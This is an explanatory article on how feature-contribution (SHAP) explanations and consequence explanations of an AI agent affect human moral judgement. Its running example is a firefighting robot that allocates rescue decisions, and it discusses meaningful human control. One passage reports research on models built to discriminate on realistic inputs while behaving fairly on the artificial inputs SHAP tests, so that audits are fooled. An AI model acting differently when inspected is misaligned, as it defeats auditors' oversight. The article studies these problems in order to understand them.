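# Explaining AI in moral decisions: how consequence explanations and feature-contribution explanations affect human judgement

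## Moral decisions shared between people and AI agents

AI agents, meaning robots or programs that perceive their surroundings and pursue goals with some independence, increasingly work alongside people in firefighting, health care and defence. Some of the decisions they share are moral ones, because they affect the welfare, rights or values of others. An agent can give a feature-contribution explanation, which shows how much each feature of the situation raised or lowered its prediction, or a consequence explanation, which shows the possible good and bad results of each option open to the team. Researchers have begun to ask whether the type of explanation affects how the person supervising the agent handles moral decisions.

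Suppose a firefighting robot searching a burning office building finds a critically injured victim. Someone has to decide whether to send in a crew to rescue the victim, when the building may soon collapse and the heat may already be more than the crew can safely bear. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology (Verhagen, 2026), includes this decision in a set of simulated fires. The simulations draw on the work of the Rotterdam Fire Brigade, which already sends robots into buildings too dangerous for its crews. Firefighters mostly steer such robots by remote control today, so the officer in charge makes every decision, but the moral difficulty grows as the robot does more by itself.

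### Who decides, and who can overrule

In dynamic task allocation, the agent assigns each decision to itself or to a person, who can override the assignment. This is a compromise between requiring an officer to approve every move of the robot, which will soon give her more work than she can handle, and letting the robot run alone, which may send a crew into a collapsing building without any person having chosen that. In Verhagen's simulations, the robot predicts how morally weighty a situation is on a scale from 0 to 6. For the rescue decision, it bases this prediction on the time left before collapse, the temperature, and the distance between the victim and the source of the fire. If the result is above a threshold set by the robot's designers, the officer decides; otherwise the robot does. A takeover occurs when the officer reassigns to herself a decision that the robot had kept. Researchers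 describe a supervisor in this position as "on the loop", in contrast to someone "in the loop", who must approve each action.

A robot of this kind is an artificial moral agent, a system that makes decisions with moral weight or decides who should make them. Designers can produce such an agent by restricting what it may do or where it may operate, by writing ethical principles into its decision procedure, by training it on human conduct, or by combining these methods. None of these methods makes the robot accountable for its decisions. Full moral agency would require people to hold the robot itself accountable, and Verhagen objects that this defeats the purpose of keeping a human responsible.

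Choosing who makes a decision is itself morally significant. If the robot underrates the moral weight of the rescue decision and keeps it, a machine decides whether to risk a crew's lives unless the officer overrides it. She therefore has to be most alert in the cases that the robot has marked as not needing her. Verhagen classifies her possible responses using signal detection theory, a standard way of scoring how well someone distinguishes signals from noise. A hit is taking over a morally weighty decision that the robot wrongly classed as light, and a miss is letting the robot keep it. Taking over a decision that really was light is a false alarm, which takes her some effort but leaves no moral decision to the machine. A miss is the serious error, and it can come from overload as easily as from boredom.

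Explanations are therefore part of the arrangement from the start. The robot has to recognise morally weighty situations well enough, but Verhagen also requires its explanations to raise the supervisor's moral awareness without biasing her decision. A designer may not be able to achieve both, because a display striking enough to make her stop and think may also suggest a particular decision.

### Moral awareness and what it is not

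The idea of moral awareness comes from a model by the psychologist James Rest, who divided ethical action into four components. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site of the University of Texas, presents a slightly modified version in which a person has to perceive the ethical dimensions of an issue, be able to decide on an ethical course, want to follow it, and carry it out. Moral awareness is the first component, which Ethics Unwrapped's *Being Your Best Self, Part 1* defines as the ability to detect and appreciate the ethical aspects of a decision one must make. Psychologists do not agree on a much more exact definition. Some require only that the person recognize the moral aspect, while others add an emotional response or require that the person treat that aspect as important.

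Work on AI agents needs a broader definition of moral awareness, because the decision may appear to be the machine's. An officer could see that a life is at stake and still think the robot is responsible for the decision. Verhagen therefore wants explanations to make people aware that the agent's behaviour traces back to them and that they are responsible for its consequences. When a person shares a decision with an agent, moral awareness means recognising both that the decision affects others' welfare, rights or values and that the person must answer for it.

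Moral judgement is separate from moral awareness. Two officers may both recognise that they must weigh the victim's life against the crew's safety, yet one sends the crew in and the other holds it back. An explanation could therefore make people aware of a moral conflict without improving their judgement.

The moral sensitivity of a situation is the rating from 0 to 6 that the robot predicts. It describes the fire rather than the officer, so a rescue can rate very high even if the person supervising it does not notice a moral issue. Rest used "moral sensitivity" differently, as his name for the perceiving component, which belongs to the person. Much of the psychological literature follows him, but research on task allocation uses the term for the situation, so readers of both need to check which meaning is intended.

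Felt responsibility is the concept closest to moral awareness and the easiest to confuse with it. It is the degree to which people hold themselves responsible, usually measured by questionnaire. People can feel responsible for an accident they could not have foreseen, or feel little responsibility even when they know that regulations make them answerable. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on people who oversee an intelligent system, uses separate questionnaire items for the moral responsibility of the overseer, the system and its developer, and for causality and knowledge. A high score for the overseer's responsibility would be some evidence of moral awareness, but it would not establish that the person had noticed whose welfare was at stake.

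Behaviour is no more reliable a guide to moral awareness. An officer who takes the rescue decision away from the robot may have recognised that lives depend on it and that she will have to answer for them, or she may doubt the robot's competence or just like to do things herself. Experimenters who count takeovers can only infer moral awareness from them unless they measure it separately.

### Control that means something

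An override button does not by itself put the officer in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, borrow the example of an operator whose only task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. The operator causes something to happen but has neither the information nor the options to influence the process. They wrote mainly about weapons, a field in which campaigners and governments had adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without a theory of what it required. Their theory draws on the philosophy of free will, where Fischer and Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it is responsive to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from a single mind to a person acting through a machine, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful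 human control, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, in which the mercury follows the temperature, not the humidity. A system can fail to do this and still produce good results for a while. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but did so by responding to the snow in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a firefighting robot might assign decisions sensibly through many fires by responding to something that only correlates with danger to life.

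The theory leaves open whose reasons the system should track. In the burning building, they could be the officer's own reasons, those behind the brigade's guidelines, or those of the lawmakers, and these may conflict. A system can also track bad reasons. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it and is therefore culpable.

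Tracing concerns the people who design or use the system. The intuition is familiar from drunk driving, where the driver is in no state to act responsibly at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink before driving. For an autonomous system, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one designer or user to be in a position to understand two things. The first is what the system can do and what effects it may have, and the second is that others may rightly blame or praise him or her for those effects. Suppose an engineer knows that a rescue robot misreads temperature in thick smoke but never expects to answer for a rescue, while an officer expects to answer for it but does not know about the fault. The robot is then outside meaningful human control, because neither person has both kinds of understanding.

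An agent is under meaningful human control when its behaviour responds to human moral reasons and can be traced to a person who understands it and is responsible for it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that, in fairness, people's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. This matters for any override, because an officer who gets only a few seconds to overrule the robot has the authority but hardly the ability. These conditions remain difficult to apply. Calvert (2025) argues in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that the concept still gives engineers too little explicit guidance and that attempts to make it practical have diverged. Reporting a single score for meaningful human control therefore requires choosing among interpretations.

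### Why an explanation seems necessary

A robot could in principle track human reasons without explaining itself, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask that its responsiveness to those reasons be demonstrable and verifiable. In their account, the person on duty must check whether the system allows her to do what she ought to do, and designers must not make that check impossible or unduly hard. An officer who sees only that the robot has kept the rescue decision cannot tell whether it was responding to the danger to life or to an irrelevant feature of the fire. An explanation supports tracking because it can help her notice when the robot has relied on the wrong feature and overrule it.

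Explanations are linked more directly to tracing, which is partly about what people understand. Philosophers speak of an epistemic condition on moral responsibility, meaning roughly that people must know enough about what they are doing to be responsible for it. Verhagen treats explanations as a way to meet this condition. When an agent offers none, people tend to explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs and intentions to it, and they may be wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss an older worry that relying on computers weakens people's sense of responsibility for the outcome. If it does, making the officer answerable by regulation will not be enough when she does not regard the decision as hers. They hope training and experience with the system will provide much of the remedy, so an explanation on a screen is at best one part of it.

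A later argument, as Verhagen reports it, would make responsibility depend even more on the humans involved. It starts from an ambiguity in the word "reasons". Attempts to measure tracking have used motivating reasons, which are mental states such as an intention or a plan, but the link between tracking and responsibility depends on normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. The fact that the victim will die without help is a reason for the officer, the engineer and a passer-by alike, so a robot's response to it does not show which of them is responsible. The conclusion is that tracing alone should settle who is responsible. That seems right, but it is no reason to stop requiring tracking of the machine, because a robot that ignores a dying victim is defective however clearly its behaviour traces back to someone. If the argument holds, responsibility for the rescue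 depends on what a particular person understood, which makes the information that person received more important.

### Disclosing and explaining

Verhagen distinguishes transparency, in which an agent discloses a goal, belief or decision, from explainability, in which it also clarifies the causes and connections behind it so that people can see why. In one of his examples, a rescue agent announces that it will save all the children first. Its human teammate may infer that the building holds many children and few adults. If the agent adds that children are the most vulnerable, the teammate no longer has to guess the reason.

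In the burning building, a message that the rescue rates 5 out of 6 and is now the officer's to decide discloses information without explaining it. A feature-contribution explanation adds how far the heat or the time left before collapse raised or lowered that rating. These contributions are commonly calculated with Shapley values, a rule for dividing a total among the things that produced it. This closely fits the definition of explaining because it connects the agent's output to its causes. A consequence explanation, for example that the victim could survive if the crew goes in and that the crew could be trapped, fits less well. It clarifies the officer's choice but reveals little about how the robot arrived at its rating or why it handed the decision to her.

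Even when an agent is open about its assignments and explains them, different explanations can lead its supervisor to think about quite different things. Two officers might face the same fire with the same power to overrule the robot, but one reads about temperatures and minutes while the other reads about who might live or die. Does the content of the explanation change what they notice, what they decide, and what they consider themselves responsible for?

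## Explaining a decision by feature contributions

A feature-contribution explanation usually has a bar for each feature of the situation. The bar's direction shows whether the feature raised or lowered the robot's rating of moral sensitivity from its average, and the bar's length shows by how much. The lengths are usually Shapley values, which come from game theory.

### Sharing out a total

Suppose Anna can earn 10 euros alone and Ben can earn 20, but together they earn 50. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for deciding how much each should receive. It considers both orders in which they could join the work and credits each person with the average amount they add to the total by joining. If Anna joins first, she adds 10 and Ben adds 40. If Ben joins first, he adds 20 and Anna adds 30. The averages, 20 for Anna and 30 for Ben, are their Shapley values and add up to the full 50.

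With more players there are more orders to average over. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give a general formula. For a game with n players, the share of player j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include j, including the empty group. |S| is the number of players in the group and v(S) is what they can earn together, so the second bracket is what j adds by joining them. The first bracket is the fraction of all joining orders in which the members of S, and no one else, come before j. With three players, this weight is one third when j joins first, one third when j joins last, and one sixth for each of the two groups that contain only one other player.

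Shapley's rule is the only one with the following four properties. The shares add up to the whole. Players who add the same amount to every group get the same share. A player who never adds anything gets nothing. If two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. Without this last property, the rule would not be unique. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that game theorists have called it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others.

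### From a game to one prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six similar existing methods share one additive form, and introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which applies Shapley's rule to a single prediction. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The worth of a group of features is the expected prediction when only those features are known. When none are known, this is the average prediction, which serves as the baseline. As the features become known one at a time, the expected prediction moves from the baseline to the actual output, and each feature is credited with the change it causes. That change can depend on the order if the model is non-linear or the features are related, so SHAP averages over all orders.

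The number of groups doubles with each added feature, and Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten features. Beyond that, Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of groups. A model with three features has only eight groups, so its values can be calculated exactly.

For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, all the averaging reduces to a single multiplication:

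contribution = coefficient × (value − average value)

The baseline is then the model's output when every feature is at its average.

### How the robot rates moral sensitivity

The robot first needs a model that predicts moral sensitivity. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, asked expert firefighters in Rotterdam which features mattered most in four kinds of decision, and started with four features for each. They wrote a survey with two versions of each decision, and 54 people rated each situation from 0 (not morally sensitive) to 6 (extremely morally sensitive). Respondents also described what changes to the situation would make their rating much higher or lower.

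This produced 1,153 data points. Eight ratings from each of 54 people make only 432, so most of the data presumably come from the changes that respondents imagined. Both versions of the rescue scenario gave 30 minutes until collapse, so the effect of time in the rescue model seems to come only from those imagined changes.

For each decision, Verhagen and colleagues fitted a linear regression, an equation that starts from a constant and adds or subtracts an amount for each feature. They dropped the duration of the fire because its effect was not statistically significant.

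| Decision | Constant | Effect of each feature on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Keep searching for victims, or switch to fighting the fire | 0.37 | Victims: +3.74 if the number is unknown, +4.63 if one, +4.65 if several. Time: +0.002 per minute left before collapse. Fire source: +0.39 if not found |
| Extinguish first, or evacuate first | 2.20 | Victims: +0.31 each. Smoke: −0.41 if spreading at normal speed, −2.22 if slowly. Fire source: +1.73 if not found |
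| Send in firefighters to locate the fire source | 3.58 | Victims: +2.27 if unclear, +3.76 if one, +3.26 if several. Time: −0.020 per minute. Temperature: −0.61 if above the safety threshold, −1.48 if below, compared with close to it |
| Send in firefighters to rescue a victim | 6.47 | Time: −0.050 per minute. Temperature: −1.91 if below the threshold. Distance from victim to fire source: −0.48 if small |

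Some of these numbers are odd. When the team is deciding whether to send firefighters to look for the source, one victim makes the situation weightier than several do, and a temperature close to the safety threshold makes it weightier than a temperature above it. The temperature result could make sense if borderline cases are the hardest to decide, but the victim result may just be survey noise. The models predict how people rate a described situation, and there is no independent measure of moral weight to check them against. Verhagen and colleagues aimed only for models that were reasonable and easy to interpret.

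### One rescue worked through

In the rescue decision, the predicted moral sensitivity M is

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

where R is the number of minutes left before collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the fire source and 0 if not. Suppose 30 minutes remain, the temperature is high and the distance is small. Then M = 6.47 − 1.50 − 0 − 0.48 = 4.49.

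Explaining the 4.49 requires an average to compare it with. Assume, purely for illustration, that fires have an average of 60 minutes left, that half of them are below the temperature threshold and that in half of them the victim is close to the source. The baseline is then 6.47 − 3.00 − 0.955 − 0.24 = 2.275, and the short formula gives three contributions:

- Time left: −0.050 × (30 − 60) = +1.50
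- Temperature: −1.91 × (0 − 0.5) = +0.955
- Distance: −0.48 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.24

These contributions and the baseline add up to 4.49 again. The officer would see a long upward bar for time, a shorter upward bar for temperature and a small downward bar for distance.

The short formula assumes that the features are independent, which they are not in a fire. In the simulation, the temperature passes the safety threshold when 50 minutes remain, so a building close to collapse is usually also hot. Verhagen and colleagues therefore had good reason to use the version of SHAP that Aas and colleagues developed for dependent features, which uses the known features to infer likely values for the others.

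The difference can be large. Suppose the averages stay the same, but half of all fires have 30 minutes left and are hot, while the other half have 90 minutes left and are cooler. Learning either the time or the temperature now reveals the other, so each gets the same contribution, about +1.23. Time no longer looks more important than temperature, even though the fire, the formula and the rating of 4.49 have not changed.

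### What the bars leave out

The officer can see that the temperature raised the rating by 0.955, but not why heat should give a decision more moral weight. Survey respondents may have pictured burns to the crew or a victim with little time to live, and the temperature bar would be the same length either way. The bar also doesn't show what might happen to anyone. The rescue model's only feature involving the victim is a distance to them.

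The bar for distance may well surprise her, because a small distance lowers the rating even though a victim close to the fire source is presumably in more danger, as is any crew sent to fetch him. Perhaps respondents found the choice clearer at small distances because sending in a crew was more obviously out of the question. A high M means that a situation is morally weighty, and an officer who reads it as a danger score will misunderstand this bar. M is also not a recommendation to send the crew in or hold it back.

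The bars do not fully explain the allocation either, because it also depends on the threshold, which Verhagen and colleagues set differently for their two robots. At a rating of 4.49, one robot would keep the rescue decision and the other would hand it to the officer, even though both would display the same bars.

Readers can also misread the sign of a contribution. Time left has a positive bar because 30 minutes is less than average, so more time would lower the rating. A hurried reader could easily think that more time would raise it. Kumar and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model with one feature whose score is highest when the feature equals 1. Someone with that value has a positive Shapley value and might conclude that increasing the feature would help, when any change would lower the score.

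In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations, including a SHAP display, of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally read the explanations correctly, but when they wanted information that an explanation did not contain, they often invented a plausible answer without noticing. Giving them additional explanations did not reliably correct the mistake. In a follow-up online study with 316 people, participants were significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions when a conversational guide pointed out what the explanation could not support and then supplied one that could.

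This suggests that an officer who wants to know what will happen to the victim may think the bars show this when they do not. However, the credit study tested comprehension, not moral awareness. An officer could have either without the other, for example by reading every bar correctly but thinking only about temperatures and not about what is at stake.

### Disputes about the numbers

Even a reader who understands the display has to rely on numbers that partly reflect the designers' choices. The most disputed choice is how to fill in the features that the calculation treats as unknown. The conditional method uses values that tend to occur with the known ones, while the interventional method draws values without regard to the known ones. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between these methods a catch-22.

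The conditional method can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. Suppose the model in the invented fires example above also includes smoke colour, with a coefficient of zero, and the smoke is dark exactly when the building is hot. Time, temperature and smoke colour now get about +0.82 each, although smoke colour has no effect on the rating. Adding this redundant feature also shrinks the bars for time and temperature. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore disagree, depending on whether the auditors counted a sensitive feature and its perfect stand-in separately.

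The interventional method assigns no contribution to smoke colour. But it tests the model on combinations of features that hardly ever occur, such as a cool building minutes from collapse. This does little harm in a linear model, because the coefficients are the same everywhere, but a complex model has learned almost nothing about such cases and its output may be meaningless. Testing on such cases also makes deliberate deception possible. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated illegally on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP uses, so the explanations made them look fair.

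Aas and colleagues treat the conditional values as the true ones. By that standard, in a test with three normally distributed features and a linear model, ordinary Kernel SHAP did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. Even slight dependence can therefore change the numbers, but the test doesn't show which version a supervisor should see. If she wants a faithful explanation, meaning one that shows what actually produced the robot's output, the interventional version seems better for a linear model because it follows the coefficients. The conditional version is more useful to someone who suspects that one feature is a proxy for another.

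The bars also depend on the choice of baseline. If the designers had compared the rescue only with fires that were on average 30 minutes from collapse, time would have had no bar, although each minute still changes the rating by 0.05. An empty bar means that a feature is at its average, not that it is irrelevant. The average may also be a strange point of comparison. No real fire is half above and half below a temperature threshold, and an officer is more likely to wonder why this rescue differs from the last one.

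More complex models bring further problems. Kumar and colleagues show that if a prediction is the product of several independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share, even when one value is far larger than the rest. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can give weight to features that are irrelevant to a prediction and none to features that are relevant. The proof shows that misleading cases exist, but not how common they are. The robot's simple regressions avoid many of these problems, but a model that captured how heat and time interact in a real fire would be more prone to them.

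Another choice is how to record a feature. The robot's models record only whether the temperature is above, below or close to a threshold, not the temperature in degrees. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that grouping a continuous feature into bands in this way can substantially change its SHAP importance even when the trained model stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) also found materially different SHAP values for a large majority of cases, although the predicted class changed in no more than 5.8 per cent of them. The ranking of the features hardly changed, however, so an officer is probably safer asking which features counted most than comparing the exact lengths of the bars.

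### What the bars can expose

The case for feature contributions is that they reveal what a model relies on, including things it should not. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and the display has a long bar for marital status. The applicant or a bank employee can object at once. A list of the possible consequences of granting or refusing the loan, such as repayment or default, could be accurate and complete without indicating that marital status influenced the decision.

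Some experimental evidence supports this. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports studies in which 818 non-experts judged models using several kinds of display, including SHAP plots. The better a display helped people understand a biased model, the more bias they perceived and the less they trusted it. Stating the contributions explicitly helped people detect bias more accurately, though the effect was small (a standardised difference of 0.22). However, changing the design could also make people perceive less bias and trust the model more, even when the model was just as biased.

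A display shows contributions only for the features that have a bar. If the bank's model uses another feature that closely tracks marital status, an interventional explanation will show that feature under its own name, and the reader has to guess the connection. It is also unclear how well people can judge individual predictions from the bars. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped users tell whether a prediction was correct. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of 3,735 interactions between people and AI, found that Shapley explanations made analysts more confident without improving their performance.

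Contesting a decision may be a more realistic use of feature contributions. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data protection law, some participants found SHAP plots confusing or possibly misleading, but the experts still considered the plots partly suitable for customers who want to contest a decision, because the customers would know "where to further inquire".

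The bars serve a similar purpose for the fire officer. The simulated victims differ in age and sex, but none of the four models uses either feature. A display of every feature in use would therefore let her confirm that the robot had not rated rescuing an older woman as less important than rescuing a young man. She could also notice that the rescue rating ignores the number of people trapped, and decide that the number should count in this fire.

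## Explaining a decision by its possible consequences

In the rescue decision, a consequence explanation has to cover the possible results of both sending the crew in and holding it back. The robot's regression produces only a rating, so those results have to come from somewhere else.

### Writing the list

Take the rescue that the robot rated 4.49 out of 6. The building will collapse in 30 minutes, the temperature is above the safety threshold, and the critically injured victim is close to the fire source. Someone who knows firefighting might write this list:

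| Option | Possible good results | Possible bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Send the crew in | The crew brings the victim out alive. The victim gets medical care sooner. | Heat injures the crew. The building collapses on the crew. The crew has to turn back without the victim. |
| Hold the crew back | No firefighter comes to harm. The crew can fight the fire, which may make a later rescue safer. | The victim dies. The victim survives but with worse injuries. |

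Verhagen and colleagues wrote their robots' consequence lists by hand before their experiment. A fire brigade could check every line of such a list in advance, but the writers would have to anticipate each situation. A single list for all rescues would be the same whether 90 minutes or five were left, and the number of versions grows quickly as the writers allow for more conditions.

A language model could instead write a new list for each fire from a description of the current conditions. The list might include things no one had planned for, such as a blocked stairwell or a child in the next room. However, the model can also describe dangers that do not exist in the building just as fluently as real ones. The officer would have to check the list herself, probably with very little time.

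### Adding probabilities

A bare list of consequences gives an unlikely harm as much space as a likely one, whoever writes it. Two different fires could both fit the list above. In fire A, a clear corridor leads to the victim. In fire B, fallen iron blocks the corridor, so the crew would have to stay inside much longer. The time left, the temperature and the distance are the same in both, so the robot rates both 4.49 and displays the same bars.

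The probabilities in this example are invented. The crew has two members, and the only deadly risk to them is a collapse that would kill both.

| | Fire A, send in | Fire A, hold back | Fire B, send in | Fire B, hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the victim survives | 60% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Chance that the crew dies | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Expected deaths | 0.42 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.90 |

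Expected deaths are the chance that the victim dies plus twice the chance that the crew dies. For sending the crew into fire A, this is 0.40 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.42. By this count, sending the crew in is much better in fire A and worse in fire B, although the list is the same for both. The officer may also weigh other considerations, such as that firefighters accepted some risk by joining the brigade, or that she must not risk two lives for a slim chance of saving one. In either case, she needs to know whether she is facing fire A or fire B.

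The probabilities could come from a statistical model that predicts survival under each option. Verhagen and colleagues' survey of moral sensitivity could not provide them. Records of real rescues would be better, but they are biased because commanders tend to send crews in when the victim looks reachable, and reachable victims probably have better chances anyway. A model that only compares survival with and without a crew would exaggerate how much the crew helps.

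### Simulating the alternative

An agent that can predict the effects of its actions can also simulate an option that it did not choose. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, proposed a way to do this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right instead of right and then up. The method answers in four steps:

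1. It turns the question into an alternative plan by adding extra value to the moves that the user asked about. The extra value fades with distance from the agent's current state, so the alternative gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour.
2. It simulates both plans with a model of how the world responds to each action.
3. It translates the simulated states into concepts that a person can understand, such as being next to the monster, and marks each outcome as good or bad.
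4. It reports the outcomes that the agent's plan would have and the alternative would not, or the outcomes unique to each.

When outcomes are uncertain, the simulation can follow the most probable event at each step, which produces one story per option. This could badly mislead the officer in fire B. Whether she sends the crew in or holds them back, the most probable result is that the victim dies and the crew survives. The explanation would show no difference between the options, even though one of them has a 10 per cent chance of killing two firefighters. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that a full chain of possible states could replace the single story. That would keep the unlikely events but give the officer more to take in.

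*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents another method, COViz, which shows videos of the results of an agent's chosen action and its second-best action side by side. In the alternative video, the agent takes the second-best action once and then returns to its usual policy. Each alternative video lasted seven steps in their studies. Amitai and colleagues found that changing a single action often makes little difference, because the agent can quickly undo it. A firefighting robot that had to hold the crew back for one step might send it in at the next, and the two videos would look almost the same. They suggest making the agent take a longer sequence of alternative actions instead.

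### Splitting a value by kind of outcome

Many reinforcement learning agents choose actions by a value, Q(s,a). This is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s, usually with later rewards counting for less. A single total doesn't show what the agent expects to gain or lose. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, used an agent that learns a separate value for each kind of reward and adds them up:

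Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

Here c stands for a kind of reward, such as damage to enemies or damage to allies. The agent picks the action with the highest total, and for each action a display can show one bar per kind of reward.

Suppose a firefighting agent receives a reward of −1 for every death, with separate components for the victim and the crew, and no reduction for later deaths. With the probabilities above, its values for fire B would be:

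- Send in: −0.85 for the victim and −0.20 for the crew, a total of −1.05
- Hold back: −0.90 for the victim and 0 for the crew, a total of −0.90

The bars show that sending the crew in improves the victim's component by only 0.05 and worsens the crew's by 0.20, so the agent would hold the crew back.

The bars do not show the probabilities, however, so a value of −0.20 could mean a 10 per cent chance of two deaths or a 20 per cent chance of one. The bars also depend on how much weight the designers gave to each kind of outcome. If the designers had given a firefighter's death twice the weight, the crew's bar would be −0.40, although the crew would be in no greater danger. An officer who sees only the bars could mistake the designers' moral judgement for a forecast.

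### Faithful explanations and useful information

The split values above are a faithful explanation, because the agent adds exactly those numbers to choose an action. A handwritten list of consequences is not faithful, because the agent doesn't use it to decide. Verhagen and colleagues' robots would have assigned every decision to the same person or machine if the designers had deleted the lists.

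The robot's own choice was whether it or the officer should decide. A faithful consequence explanation of that choice would compare the possible consequences of each option, but the robot did not calculate them.

The list can still be what the officer needs, since her task is to decide about the rescue. But she may mistake it for the robot's reasoning. If she believes the robot weighs the victim's life against the crew's, she may leave it decisions that she would make herself if she knew it was using three features and a threshold. This mistake would undermine the understanding that meaningful human control requires. The designers could reduce the risk by labelling the list as information about the rescue instead of as the robot's reasons.

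Even when an agent learns from outcomes, its designers may be unable to recover which outcomes it expected. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove this with a simple example in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* An agent can take either of two routes, and the best reward on each is 2. The value of the starting point is therefore 2 whichever route the agent expects to take, so its designers cannot work out the expected route from that value.

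Yau and colleagues solve this by recording the agent's expectations during training. Each time the agent updates a value, it also updates a "belief map", a running tally of the situations it expects to reach. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that situation and adding the results gives exactly the agent's value. This equality is guaranteed for simple tables that start at zero but not for neural networks, although the method also worked well in their tests with networks.

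An agent's recorded expectations can faithfully reflect what it learned and still be wrong about what will happen. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. Its belief map showed that it overestimated the chance of exceeding 21 if it took another card, which explained why it stopped too early. A simulation of the actual game would not have revealed this error. An engineer repairing the agent needs to see the error, but an officer deciding about a rescue needs an accurate forecast.

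Expecting an outcome is also different from aiming at it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for whether an outcome was intended. An agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Suppose an agent sends the crew in, expecting that the victim will survive and that the crew will suffer burns. If the victim were certain to survive either way, holding the crew back would be just as good, so the agent intended the victim's survival. If the crew were certain to suffer the same burns outside, holding it back would still be worse, because the victim would be likely to die, so the burns are a side effect. A list of both outcomes could be complete and accurate without showing which one the agent intended.

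### Where the method breaks down

Wrong forecasts matter most when the options are close in expected deaths. In fire B, sending the crew in reduces expected deaths only if the chance of a deadly collapse is below 2.5 per cent. A model based on a few past collapses could hardly distinguish 2 per cent from 3. In fire A, holding the crew back is better only if the risk exceeds 25 per cent, so even a poor estimate would be good enough. Showing a range for each probability would help the officer see whether an error in the forecast could change which option is better.

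A list can also leave people out. The one above includes the victim and the crew but not other people in the building, or someone across the city who may need the same crew an hour later. An agent that learns values has the same limitation, because a group that does not appear in its rewards has no bar. The bars can still add up to the agent's total value. This shows only that the display matches the agent, but the officer might think it means nothing is missing.

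Distant effects disappear in a similar way. A seven-step simulation cannot show what happens at the eighth step. Learned values extend further but usually give less weight to later rewards. In Anderson and colleagues' agent, each additional decision reduces the weight by 10 per cent, so a reward 20 decisions away counts for about 12 per cent of its full value. Lung disease that a firefighter developed years after the rescue would barely affect such a value, even if the designers had included it.

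Some moral reasons concern rights or fairness rather than outcomes. Suppose the officer could send either a firefighter who has volunteered or one who has refused, and both face the same risk and have the same chance of saving the victim. The forecasts are identical, but ordering in the one who refused may violate his rights. Or suppose two victims have equal chances and the crew can reach only one. Drawing lots would give the same expected number of survivors as favouring a friend, but only drawing lots is fair.

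A designer could add "you would break a promise" to the list of bad results. This would at least remind the officer of a promise to return for a trapped victim. But it treats a broken promise as a bad result to minimise, so breaking one promise would look right whenever it prevented two other people from breaking theirs. Many people think a promise binds the person who made it more directly than this implies. A separate line for duties and rights would represent such reasons better, but the display would no longer be purely a consequence explanation.

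### Comparisons in games and driving

Most studies comparing outcome-based and feature-based explanations have used games or driving simulations. These studies measured how well people understood an agent or how highly they rated an explanation, not moral awareness.

Anderson and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation most directly. They recruited 124 people with no background in AI to watch an agent choose what to attack in a simple strategy game. One group saw reward bars, which showed the agent's predicted score for each kind of outcome. Another saw saliency maps, a feature-based explanation that highlights the parts of the input that most affect the agent's calculation. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only the game. Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing any explanation for it, and at the end they described how the agent worked.

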